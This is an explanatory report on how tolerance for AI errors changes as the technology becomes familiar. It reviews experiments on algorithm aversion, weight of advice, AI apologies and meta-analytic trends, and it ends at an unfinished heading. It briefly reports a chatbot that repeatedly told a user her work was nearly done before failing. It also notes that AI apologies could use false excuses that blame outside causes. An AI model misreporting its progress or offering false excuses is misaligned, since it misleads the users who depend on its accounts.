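# How tolerance for AI errors changes as the technology becomes familiar

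## What does it mean to tolerate an AI error?

Tolerance for AI errors is the degree to which people and institutions keep relying on an AI system, or decline to punish it, after they know it has made a mistake. The subject is older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared statistical formulas with human judges in predicting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas predicted better. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) recount in *Algorithm appreciation* that the experts were sceptical of such findings. Researchers now study how people react to the mistakes of chatbots, forecasting models and driverless cars. How this tolerance changes as the technology becomes familiar matters to anyone who has to decide when an imperfect system is good enough to release.

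On March 10, 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed a stretch of the A3, one of Germany's most important motorways, as closed southbound near Wiesbaden. According to the City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours*, the error lasted more than half a day, and a large number of drivers left the motorway for supposed detours, many of them through the city at rush hour. This counts as an AI error in the ordinary sense of the term. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, included an earlier routing mistake by the same app in its monitor of AI incidents, under the title *Google Maps Error Strands Tourists in Australian Wilderness for a Week* (2024), because AI systems generate the routes.

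Imagine four drivers stuck in Wiesbaden that day. The first blames the usual traffic and never learns that the motorway was open. The second reads about the error that evening, shrugs, and uses the app again the next morning. The third keeps the app but now checks a second traffic service before leaving a motorway on its advice, and the fourth deletes the app.

Only the driver who shrugged has clearly tolerated the error. The driver who never found out hasn't, because tolerating an error requires knowing about it, and the driver who deleted the app refused to. The driver who now checks a second service is a mixed case, still using the app but more warily. This may well be the most sensible of the four responses. When Google Maps wrongly showed motorways across Germany as closed in May 2025, users who checked another service or the news avoided the jams, according to TechSpot's *German roads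 thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed* (2025).

Continued use of an AI system is evidence of tolerance only if the user knew about the error and could have used something else. A driver who keeps using a navigation app after it makes a mistake may have forgiven the mistake, not noticed it, or had no other map. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a log of app use alone.

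Reactions to chatbot errors vary in much the same way, and how they vary depends on the kind of error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies by chatbots, sorted users' reactions to three kinds. It coded 40% of reactions to a biased answer as treating the error as minor, compared with about 18% for a plain factual error. Reactions to hallucinations, which are answers the system has made up, were more divided: about 20% accepted that AI can make mistakes, another 20% made trust depend on the system's future performance, 17.5% expressed a loss of trust, and 15.5% anticipated a change in how the person would use AI. These figures reflect what people expected to do rather than observed behavior.

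### Trust, reliance and aversion

Trust is the belief that a system will perform well, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output, or of using the system at all. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of research on human decisions made with AI advice, keeps the two separate because a person may rate a system poorly and still have to rely on it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats reliance, for simplicity, as either engaging or disengaging a machine, but notes that in practice it is often more graded.

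Evidence from chatbots suggests that people who keep using a system after a bad mistake do not necessarily trust it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used diaries, interviews, and home and office visits to study 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One of them, a business owner, asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She wrote the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot because she thought it had done her far more good than harm over time. An American medical student asked for investment advice, got an invented figure, and laughed it off. "It isn't supposed to be reliable," he said, adding that his trust could not break because he had never had any.

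Beacock and colleagues found people who tolerated a chatbot's errors while barely trusting it. The finding is limited because they recruited only people who already used chatbots every day, which excluded anyone who had quit after a bad error. But the cases still show that tolerance doesn't require trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports the same pattern among students, who considered teaching assistants and instructors more knowledgeable and reliable than AI but turned to AI more, for social reasons. Anyone predicting either group's behaviour from a trust questionnaire would have been wrong.

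Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is at least as accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), whose paper *Algorithm Aversion* made the term famous, used it more narrowly to mean avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err. They give the example of a traffic jam. A driver who abandons the usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late will shrug it off, but if a GPS device makes the same mistake, they suggest, many drivers will hesitate to use it again. Logg and colleagues use the term algorithm appreciation for the opposite tendency, which is to give more weight to the same advice when it appears to come from an algorithm rather than a person.

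Writers have since used "aversion" more broadly. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) finds that the term covers preferring a human when the algorithm performs better, when nobody knows which performs better, and when the human performs better. Only the first preference looks like a mistake, and the last looks sensible. The paper also separates the preference from its causes. One cause is "asymmetrical forgiveness", a stronger negative reaction to an algorithm's error than to a human's, and this is the one that bears directly on error tolerance. Other causes, such as a wish to stay in control or a moral objection to machine judgement, can lead people to avoid a system they have never seen make an error. For example, a patient who refuses a diagnostic program on principle is averse to it, but the refusal is not evidence of how patients react to its mistakes.

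People can tolerate AI errors too much or too little. Raees and Papangelis use "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. A driver who follows a navigation app down a closed dirt road is over-relying on it, while one who deletes the app even though it is right nearly every time is under-relying on it.

### How to measure it

One way to measure tolerance is to make people choose between a human and a machine. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to forecast how well business school applicants would do, and had them stake a cash bonus on either a statistical model or a human forecaster, who in most of the studies was the participant. The bonus gives people a reason to choose whichever they think will do best. But the choice covers every forecast in the round, so it can't identify someone who would have used the model for half of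 them. Logg and colleagues object that people who choose themselves over the machine may only be showing that they think highly of their own judgement. The choice also depends on what people know about the machine. *In Praise of Computation* found that people given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm split about equally, and that a significant number shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it.

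Asking people how much they would pay to use an AI tool measures their tolerance for its errors more finely than asking whether they would use it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants saw an AI tool make one, three or five errors and then bid for the chance to use it on a paid task. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The drop from one error to five was a little over a fifth, which a yes-or-no question could easily have missed.

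Weight of advice is the standard measure in experiments where people receive a recommendation and may revise their own answer. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final estimate. The weight is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant has travelled:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a driver expects a journey to take 100 minutes, the app predicts 140, and the driver then plans for 120. The driver has moved 20 of a possible 40 minutes towards the app's prediction, so the weight on the app's advice is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. Ignoring the app would give a weight of 0, and adopting its prediction would give 1. Suppose the app then makes a bad mistake. The following week, the same driver sees the same two estimates but plans for only 110, so the weight drops to 0.25. That drop measures how little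 the driver tolerated the error, whereas a single weight with no error before it measures only reliance.

A few people fall outside the range because they move away from the advice or overshoot it, and Logg and colleagues follow the usual practice of counting them as 0 or 1. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. More importantly, people undervalue nearly everybody's advice. Someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should generally average it with their own estimate, which is a weight of 0.5, but Logg and colleagues report that people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way. A weight of 0.3 for an algorithm therefore doesn't prove that people particularly dislike algorithms. Testing that requires a comparison group that gets identical advice labeled as coming from a human.

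To compare results from studies that use different scales, researchers convert them into an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individuals within the groups. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, people gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when the same advice was labeled as coming from a human. The spread was about 0.36, so d is 0.15 ÷ 0.36, or 0.42. Where effect sizes in this report are signed, a positive d means a better response to AI than to a human, and a negative d means a worse one. The spread here is more than twice the difference between the averages, so many individuals went against the trend.

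A more direct approach is to ask people what error rate they would accept, such as how many wrong diagnoses in a thousand or how many crashes per million miles. A regulator could use the answer more readily than any number from an experiment on advice. But respondents face no consequences for their answers, and someone who demands perfection in a survey may still ride in an imperfect driverless taxi. Sunstein and Gaffe list how hypothetical situations relate to real life among the open questions about algorithm aversion in general.

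Finally, the sanctions that people and institutions actually impose show the enforced standard, the level of reliability below which users leave, regulators intervene, courts penalise or clients refuse to pay. This can differ from the stated standard for years. In the Wiesbaden case, Andreas Kowol, the head of the city's transport department, called the error unacceptable and said that Google must correct such reports "within minutes, not hours". He stated a standard, but the city would have had to penalise Google for missing it, for example with a fine, to enforce it. Sanctions also miss errors that nobody has noticed, so an absence of sanctions may mean that an institution is forgiving or that it doesn't know what is going wrong.

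### Three ways for a technology to stop being new

"Familiar", like "tolerance", has several meanings. It can refer to one person's experience with a system, the spread of the technology through society, or the fading of the inflated promises that came with it. These often happen together, so they are easy to confuse, but they may change tolerance in different directions.

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people may be willing to trust an algorithm they have never used, but lose confidence once they see it perform and inevitably make mistakes. On that account, experience lowers tolerance. Experience could equally raise tolerance if users learn which tasks the system handles well and use it only for those. Or users may check less over time, which is called automation complacency, and not tolerate errors so much as fail to notice them.

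A technology can also become familiar to people who have barely used it. Logg and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that most people are comfortable with weather forecasts from computer models because the models have been in wide use for decades, while fashion advice from an algorithm still seems odd. Wide use can also make institutions less forgiving, because it multiplies the harm from a single error. In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed Scotland's A9 as closed and sent so many cars down a single-lane road that some drivers had to reverse out. Speeding traffic also endangered residents along the road, whether or not they had ever opened the app (deCourville, 2026, *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland*). Kowol gave the platform's wide use as a reason for demanding faster corrections.

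The third meaning concerns expectations. People judge a mistake against what they thought they were getting, which is why Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants in some of their studies how the model had performed compared with their expectations, separately from how much confidence they had in it. The medical student who never expected reliability had no reason to be disappointed by the invented figure, but someone who had believed an advertisement for a near-perfect assistant would have been much more upset by it. When a period of hype ends, people may therefore be angry while the promises are failing and more patient once they have stopped believing them.

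One person can easily have some of these three kinds of familiarity without the others. Somebody who opens a chatbot for the first time in late 2026 has no experience of it, but lives among people who use one every day and has heard several years of both promises and complaints. Experimenters can isolate the effect of a little personal experience by randomly assigning some participants to watch a model make 15 forecasts and others to watch none, as Dietvorst and colleagues did. They can't randomly assign a society to ten years of chatbots, so evidence about spread and expectations has to come largely from comparing different years or countries. The systems also improve over those years, so people who complain less may just have seen fewer mistakes.

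## Do people punish a machine's mistake more than a person's?

The best-known evidence that people punish a machine's mistake more than a person's comes from five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, who asked a total of 2,367 people to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. The experiments support a narrower claim than the one people usually cite them for.

### Betting on a model after seeing it err

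In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer. They read a short file on a real business school student, with facts such as test scores and the quality of the interview, and predicted how successful that student had been, as a percentile among classmates. The researchers told them that analysts had built a statistical model to make the same prediction from the same facts. They then assigned each participant at random to one of four groups:

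- People in the control group saw no forecasts.
- People in the human group made 15 forecasts themselves and learned the right answer after each one.
- People in the model group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, along with the right answers.
- People in the combined group made 15 forecasts and saw their own answer, the model's answer and the right answer each time.

Participants then made ten forecasts for money. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. Each forecast that counted earned them $1 if it was within five percentile points of the truth.

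In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and the researchers tried three ways of paying them. Studies 3a and 3b used a different task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers, in which the model had a much bigger lead. In Study 4, each participant saw exactly what one person in Study 1 had seen, then bet on either the model or that person.

The model beat the humans in every study. The table shows how much larger the humans' average error was than the model's in the practice rounds, and people's confidence in the model on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

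| Study | Task | Human alternative | Extra human error | Confidence in model, control group | Confidence in model, model group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students | Participant | 15% | 3.04 | 2.49 |
| 2 | Students | Participant | 29% | no such group | no such group |
| 3a | States | Participant | 97% | 3.40 | 3.34 |
| 3b | States | Participant | 90% | 3.75 | 3.34 |
| 4 | Students | Stranger | 15% | 3.30 | 2.86 |

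In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. The difference was significant in each study even for people who had also seen the human's forecasts. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and the model's were closer on average for 610 of them. Seeing the human's errors did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the human. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

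The size of the effect varied a lot between studies. The published test results for the combined group imply that seeing the model's forecasts correlated with betting against it at about 0.38 in Study 1, 0.23 in Study 4, 0.15 in Study 3b and 0.12 in Study 3a. A correlation of 0 would mean no link, and 1 would mean a perfect one.

Study 3a gave weaker evidence than the others. Confidence in the model barely differed between the control group and the model group. Among people who had seen the model win, the drop in betting on it could have been due to chance, since a difference at least that large would turn up about 11% of the time if there were no real effect. Dietvorst and colleagues had also seen weaker results in similar earlier studies, so they repeated Study 3a with 1,036 people as Study 3b. This time the drop was clear, including among people who had seen the model win.

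The effect was larger for students than for states, and the model was also much worse at predicting students. It missed a student's percentile by about 23 points on average. If the percentiles were evenly spread, someone who answered "50" every time would have missed by about 25. People who saw the model's forecasts had good reason to lose confidence in it. In Study 1, the control group guessed that the model would be within five points 47% of the time, and the group that had seen its forecasts guessed 28%. The true figure was about 18%, so seeing the forecasts made people's beliefs more accurate. They were still wrong to bet on a human instead, because the human came that close only 14% of the time.

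The state-ranking model was much better, missing by only about four places out of 50, and people penalized it less for its errors. The two tasks differed in other ways: participants in the state-ranking task were recruited online and paid for a single forecast. But the pattern suggests that people respond to how bad the errors are as well as to whether a person or a machine makes them.

People seem to have been harsher on the model than on the human, though they lost some confidence in the human too. Seeing the model's forecasts significantly lowered confidence in the model in all four studies, while seeing the human's forecasts significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4. This comparison can mislead, because two drops of similar size can differ in statistical significance. In Study 4, where the human was a stranger, confidence in the model was 0.44 points lower in the model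 group than in the control group, and confidence in the stranger was 0.32 points lower in the human group. Averaging over all four groups widens the gap, with drops of roughly 0.43 points for the model and 0.18 for the stranger.

Lost confidence in the model doesn't fully explain the bets either. After seeing the model's forecasts, participants were about equally confident in the model and the human, yet most still bet on the human. They seem to have treated the human as the default and wanted a reason to switch. Self-confidence also seems to have played a part in Study 2. When the researchers paid for any forecast within 20 points of the truth, an easier target, more people bet on themselves. They were no less confident in the model than under the other payment rules, but they were more confident in their own forecasts.

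### Taking advice before seeing any errors

Logg and colleagues studied how people use an algorithm's advice when they know nothing about its track record. The advice was the average of earlier participants' guesses. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully describe the average either as other people's estimate or as an algorithm's output.

People relied more on advice labelled as coming from an algorithm when they guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, and also in tasks that seem less suited to a machine. People predicting where songs would place on the Billboard chart gave the advice an average weight of 0.37 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.21 when they thought it came from people. For predictions of how much one person would like another on a date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. The team also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly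 through the mailing list of a society for judgement and decision-making research, to predict the dating result. On average, they expected people to favour the human advice, by a slightly larger margin than people actually favoured the algorithm's.

The preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Logg and colleagues used the state-ranking task from Dietvorst's Study 3a and showed participants no past forecasts. When the alternative was another participant, 88% based their bonus on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was themselves. People were equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but they rated their own estimate more highly than a stranger's.

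Experts were less receptive to advice from algorithms. Logg and colleagues gave 301 members of the public and 70 American national security professionals the same three forecasting questions, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals largely ignored both. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm. I would not generalise far from three questions, and the groups differed in much besides expertise. For instance, 67 of the 70 professionals were men.

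The two papers are compatible because Logg and colleagues studied people who had seen no errors, while most of the people in Dietvorst's experiments had seen some. Dietvorst's control groups, which had seen none, either preferred the model or split about evenly between the model and the human, as Logg and colleagues point out. Together, the results suggest that people willingly use an algorithm until they see it make a mistake, as when someone deletes a new navigation app after its first false road closure. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers nonetheless cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms.

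Other researchers have found conflicting results on how people respond after an error. Logg and colleagues report that Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2002 that people relied more on human judgement after seeing an algorithm err. But Dijkstra found in 1999 that people who preferred a computer "expert system" to a human kept that preference after seeing the system make mistakes. Logg and colleagues' own use of the state-ranking task doesn't resolve the conflict, because they repeated only the part in which participants see no forecasts. Even in that part, the results differed somewhat from the original. The original control group was about evenly split, whereas two-thirds of the new participants chose the algorithm over themselves.

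### Which tasks people want AI to do

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to reconcile the conflicting findings. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, they pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI to a human only when the AI seems more capable than a human at the task and the task doesn't seem to call for personal treatment. People leaned towards AI when both conditions held (average effect size 0.27) and towards humans when either failed (average −0.50).

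According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, attributes the resistance to people's wish to be seen as unique. They think of AI as working by rote, and they want a doctor or recruiter who can recognise their particular circumstances.

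Results vary widely around these averages. An analysis in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, which leaves out eight extreme results, implies that a new study of a capable AI doing an impersonal task would have an 80% chance of finding an effect size between −0.14 and 0.67. So even under the conditions most favourable to AI, some studies should find a mild preference for humans. The supplement also shows signs of publication bias in studies of personal tasks at which AI seems less capable than humans, so the published results for those tasks may be skewed.

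Qin and colleagues also compared countries and found a stronger preference for AI where unemployment was low. Lu suggests that people who worry about AI replacing them are less likely to embrace it. The preference for humans was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use, which is evidence against the idea that a society becomes more accepting of AI as it gets used to computers. But countries differ in many other ways, and researchers in highly connected countries may have asked about different tasks. The newest articles in the pool date from 2022, so the comparison is also weak evidence about people who have lived with modern chatbots.

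Most importantly, the pooled data combine Dietvorst's experiments on people who had seen errors with Logg's on people who had not. The averages can help predict where people will resist AI from the start, but they can't show whether people forgive its errors less than a person's.

### The same mistake from an AI and a human

Two experiments on apologies, published in *AI & Society* in 2026, test forgiveness more directly. According to OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a vendor's summary of the research, participants estimated people's weight or scored their attractiveness with advice from either an AI or a human expert. The adviser gave accurate estimates at first, then made a large error and either apologised in one of three ways or did nothing.

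After the adviser made a mistake and apologised, the weight people gave its advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. But people's stated confidence in the advice did not fall significantly more for the AI than for the human expert.

The difference in reliance supports the claim that people are harsher on machines, but the size of a drop depends on how much people relied on the adviser before the error. Suppose they gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.75 and the human's 0.64, and these weights fell by 0.45 and 0.34 after the error. Both would then be 0.30. The AI would have lost more, but only because people relied on it more at the start, as Logg's results suggest they would. Whether that counts as harsher punishment depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know how many users it will lose after an error cares about the drop, while a hospital choosing between an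 AI and a human adviser cares about how much people still rely on each.

The AI's loss was also greater for estimates of weight, which have a right answer, than for scores of attractiveness, which are a matter of opinion. People expect a machine to get things like weight right, and this expectation, which favors the AI at first, may count against it after a mistake.

A plain apology from the AI did not restore reliance. Giving a reason helped in the weight task. Blaming something outside the AI, such as a lack of similar images in the information it had received, worked best, while admitting the tool's own limits worked less well. Blaming outside causes also worked better for the AI than for the human expert. An earlier experiment, *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021), found a similar pattern among 193 people who played an investment game with advice from an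 AI agent. Blaming outside causes regained more trust when the agent was machine-like, while accepting the blame regained more when it was human-like.

A developer could use these findings to win back users with a false excuse after an error that was the system's fault. Those users would then rely on the system more than they should.

People don't seem to be more vindictive towards machines in general. Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, reports on experiments in which more than 6,000 participants could give up some of their own money to punish a person or machine that had treated them unfairly. They retaliated against machines just as often as against people. But people may respond to errors for a different reason than they respond to unfairness. Someone who abandons a bad forecaster may only want better forecasts, not revenge.

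### Why a machine's mistake might count for more

A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. The control group in Study 3b did expect too much of the model, thinking it would get 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right when it got about 6. But they overestimated themselves by a larger proportion, expecting to get 16.7 right when the true figure for humans was 2.2.

After seeing the errors, people who had seen only the model's forecasts expected it to get 15.2 states right, half of what the control group expected of it. People who had made only their own forecasts expected to get 8.4 right, also half of what the control group expected of themselves. By this measure, people marked down the model and themselves at the same rate, and expectations of the model fell further only because they had been higher.

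High expectations therefore explain part of the harsher reaction, but a demand for perfection doesn't explain the bets. People who insisted on perfect forecasts should have bet on whichever forecaster they thought more likely to produce one, and in every group they thought that was the model. Among the people in Dietvorst and colleagues' Study 3b who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who had not seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. People also didn't always report disappointment. In Study 3a, the model group said on average that the model had done about as well as they expected.

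A subtler explanation is diminishing sensitivity to error, which means that the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one bothers people more than the same difference between two bad forecasts. Suppose the annoyance a miss causes equals the square root of its size. A model that always misses by 4 then causes an annoyance of 2 each time. A human who is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half has a larger average miss of 5. But the average annoyance is only about 1.6. Someone who felt this way would choose the less accurate human even while holding humans and machines to the same standard.

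Diminishing sensitivity can explain Dietvorst's results only if people believed that the human was more likely to be nearly right. In Study 1, the model group, who had seen the model's errors but not their own, did believe this. They thought the model would come within five points 28% of the time and that they would 33% of the time. The combined group, who had seen both, favoured the model by 37% to 32%, but they were also reluctant to bet on it. Diminishing sensitivity can't easily explain their reluctance, though none of the five studies directly measured how much misses of different sizes bothered people.

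People may also reject a machine because they think it can't learn. If a human will do better next time and a model won't, the model's error is a worse sign for future performance, and a single error may also reveal more about a machine that repeats its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the two on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). The average for learning from mistakes ranged from 3.67 to 3.91 across four studies, and it was nearly as high for improving with practice. Participants thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, so their doubts about its learning weren't just a general dislike of it.

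These ratings show that people held the belief, but not that it caused them to abandon the model. To test that, researchers would have to convince some participants that the model could learn, then compare their bets with other people's. In the apology experiments, an apology in which the AI admitted its own limitations and implied that it would improve restored less reliance on the weight task than one that blamed outside causes. This is consistent with people thinking of an AI's ability as fixed, although the two apologies also differed in whether the AI took the blame.

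The belief that a machine will not improve was correct for Dietvorst's model, a formula that stayed the same throughout each experiment. It is less accurate for a chatbot that its developer updates every few months. A user who has watched a chatbot improve has a reason to forgive its mistakes that Dietvorst's participants did not have.

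## Has reluctance to rely on AI faded as AI became common?

Logg and colleagues think people got used to computer weather forecasts. If people are getting used to AI in the same way, reluctance should be weaker in newer experiments than in older ones. Two teams have pooled experiments that compared responses to AI with responses to humans, and both found that reluctance was weaker, on average, in more recent publications. The decline is clearer in what people think and feel about AI than in whether they rely on it, and it could have several causes other than familiarity.

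### Two decades of experiments

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from experiments with 76,142 people. The average was −0.21, a mild preference for humans. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen response to an AI in a typical experiment would be more favorable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference.

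The team split the results by publication date and by type of response. The types are judgements (beliefs about the AI, such as how competent it seems), feelings (such as liking it or being uncomfortable with it) and behaviour (using it or intending to). The table gives the average effect sizes from *Descriptive Statistics*, the team's online statistical output.

| Published | Number of results | All responses | Judgements | Feelings | Behaviour |
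|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–14 | 29 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–19 | 97 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| From 2020 | 300 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

Overall reluctance showed no clear change before 2020, then dropped by about 70%. In terms of the random draw, the AI's chance of getting the better response rose from 38% in 2015–19 to 47% from 2020. Judgements improved in every period and ended near zero, which means people in recent experiments rated AI about as competent as humans. Feelings and behaviour were still negative. The top row is weak evidence because it divides 14 results among three types of response.

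Behaviour matters most for error tolerance because it comes closest to reliance, but it shows the weakest evidence of change. The behavioural average rose from −0.32 in 2015–19 to −0.19 from 2020, an improvement of 0.13. The published standard errors imply a margin of error of roughly 0.33 either way on that improvement, so behaviour may not have changed. The improvements in judgements (0.33) and feelings (0.43) are too large to attribute to chance. Many of the "behavioural" results are also probably statements of intent, because the team put 131 results in that category but marked only 67 in the whole dataset as having a behavioural outcome.

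Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with about 119,000 people and found an average of −0.15, a slight reluctance to rely on AI. They estimated that the effect size rose by 0.020 a year. At that rate, an experiment published ten years after an otherwise similar one should find an effect 0.20 higher, enough to turn the average reluctance into a slight preference for AI. But the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.38 per decade. The two teams also searched much the same literature and probably included many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent findings would be.

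Li and colleagues also found a gap between attitudes and behaviour. The simple averages were similar, at −0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour, but behavioural measures were 0.27 lower than attitudes after the team accounted for other differences between the studies. For example, a patient may rate a diagnostic program as highly as a doctor but still book an appointment with the doctor.

### What else could produce the trend

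Both teams estimated the trend with a meta-regression, which fits a line through the results of many studies. Imagine a chart with one dot for each result, its publication year along the bottom and its effect size up the side. Precise studies pull harder on the line than imprecise ones, and the slope of the line is the trend. Li and colleagues included 21 other features of the studies in the same equation:

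effect size = constant + 0.020 × year + contributions of the other features + unexplained differences between results + sampling error

The other features include whether the task involved a moral judgement, whether the AI gave advice or acted by itself, and whether the participants were students. Because the equation includes these features, the slope compares studies from different years that are alike in those respects. It can still mislead if studies changed over the years in a way the equation leaves out.

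One such respect is whether the AI is compared with an expert or a non-expert. In Zehnle's data, the average effect was −0.27 for comparisons with experts and 0.01 for comparisons with non-experts. Suppose neither average changes over time, but all the early experiments use experts and only half of the later ones do. The overall average would then rise from −0.27 to −0.13 without anybody changing their mind. That would account for nearly half of the improvement after 2019. Li and colleagues did not include the human's expertise in their equation.

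The mix of tasks and machines studied could have the same effect. The average in Zehnle's data was −0.45 for legal and public safety uses, −0.12 for operations and management, and −0.83 for anything described as a robot, so a shift in research from robots to software would look like growing acceptance. Li's equation partly addresses this because it includes moral relevance, privacy and how human-like the AI was.

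The people in the experiments may have changed too. Li and colleagues expected acceptance to rise as people got used to AI in daily life. They adjusted for age, gender, student status and whether the study took place in an English-speaking country, but they had no data on participants' earlier experience with AI. Their analysis by year of publication therefore can't test this explanation against the others. Comparisons between countries give some reason to doubt it, since Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for humans where internet use was high.

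Research fashions are harder to adjust for. After 2015, a researcher who had read Dietvorst and colleagues would naturally look for aversion. In 2019, Logg and colleagues named the opposite tendency, which gave researchers a reason to look for tasks where people prefer the algorithm. The drop in Zehnle's data begins with articles published in 2020. The timing may be a coincidence. Li and colleagues found little sign that disappointing results had gone unpublished, but checks for publication bias can't detect a change in what researchers across the field choose to study.

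AI may also simply have got better. A person who rated AI poorly in 2005 and highly in 2022 may have been right both times, and is better informed but not necessarily more forgiving. In Zehnle's data, people responded worst to AI that performed worse than the human (−0.53), less badly to AI that performed equally well (−0.23), and about neutrally to AI that performed better (−0.11, which could be chance). But 275 of the 440 results have no such comparison on record, presumably because the experimenters didn't give participants one, so those participants had to rely on what they already believed about AI. If they had noticed real systems improving, they would have judged AI more competent, and judgements of competence did rise to zero.

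People may also give a machine credit for improving, apart from how good it is now. In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 905 participants, some of them about tattoo design. The preference for humans over AI was significantly smaller when both improved over time than when both produced consistently good work. Dietvorst's participants had doubted that a model could learn from its mistakes. The tattoo experiments suggest that evidence of improvement weakens the preference for humans, and people who have followed chatbots since 2022 have seen plenty of such evidence. However, the experiments measured how people evaluated the work, not whether they stuck with an AI after an error.

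Even if the trend is entirely real, the publication year is little help in predicting how people will respond to a particular system. Zehnle's figures imply that a new study could easily find an effect anywhere from −1.20, a very strong preference for the human, to 0.78, a strong preference for the AI. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a third of experiments would favour the AI. More than half of the variation that isn't due to chance is between results in the same article, and the year can't explain it because those results share a publication date. A hospital trying to predict how patients will react to a diagnostic program would learn more from what the program does, and who would otherwise do it, than from knowing that average attitudes have improved since 2019.

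### Accepting AI and forgiving its mistakes

Both meta-analyses compare responses to AI and to humans in general. Neither team recorded whether participants had seen the AI fail, so the results don't isolate the reaction to a visible error that Dietvorst and colleagues studied. People could be much more willing to try AI than they were ten years ago and still abandon it just as quickly after an error.

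Li and colleagues' closest measure of errors was reliability, meaning that people could expect the AI to perform consistently, with a low margin of error. They classed the AI as reliable in 78 results and as unreliable or error-prone in the other 209. Reliability had no detectable effect on acceptance. The estimated effect was −0.08, and values from about −0.22 to 0.07 fit the data, which rules out a large benefit on average. They also found no effect when they analyzed reliability without the other features.

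Capability, by contrast, had the largest effect of any feature. When participants thought the AI was better than humans at the task, the effect size was 0.48 higher. Only 21 results were in that category, but the finding held when the team re-ran the analysis in several other ways.

Li and colleagues had expected reliability to have two opposing effects. A consistent system is more predictable, which should make people more willing to use it, but consistency can also suggest that the system makes the same mistakes every time. These effects could cancel out, which might explain why people would care whether an AI is better than a human but not whether it is reliable.

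A simpler explanation may be that information about capability includes a comparison with human performance, while information about reliability often doesn't. If a hospital tells a patient that its program misreads 2% of scans, the patient can't tell whether that is good without knowing what percentage a radiologist misreads. A yes-or-no category also puts error rates of 1% and 10% together if both count as low, so it could miss a point at which people start to object.

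The finding is about what people expected of an AI, not how they reacted to seeing it make a mistake, so it doesn't show that people are indifferent to mistakes. It does suggest that developers would win over more people by showing that their system outperforms the person it would replace than by advertising a low error rate.

### Evidence since ChatGPT

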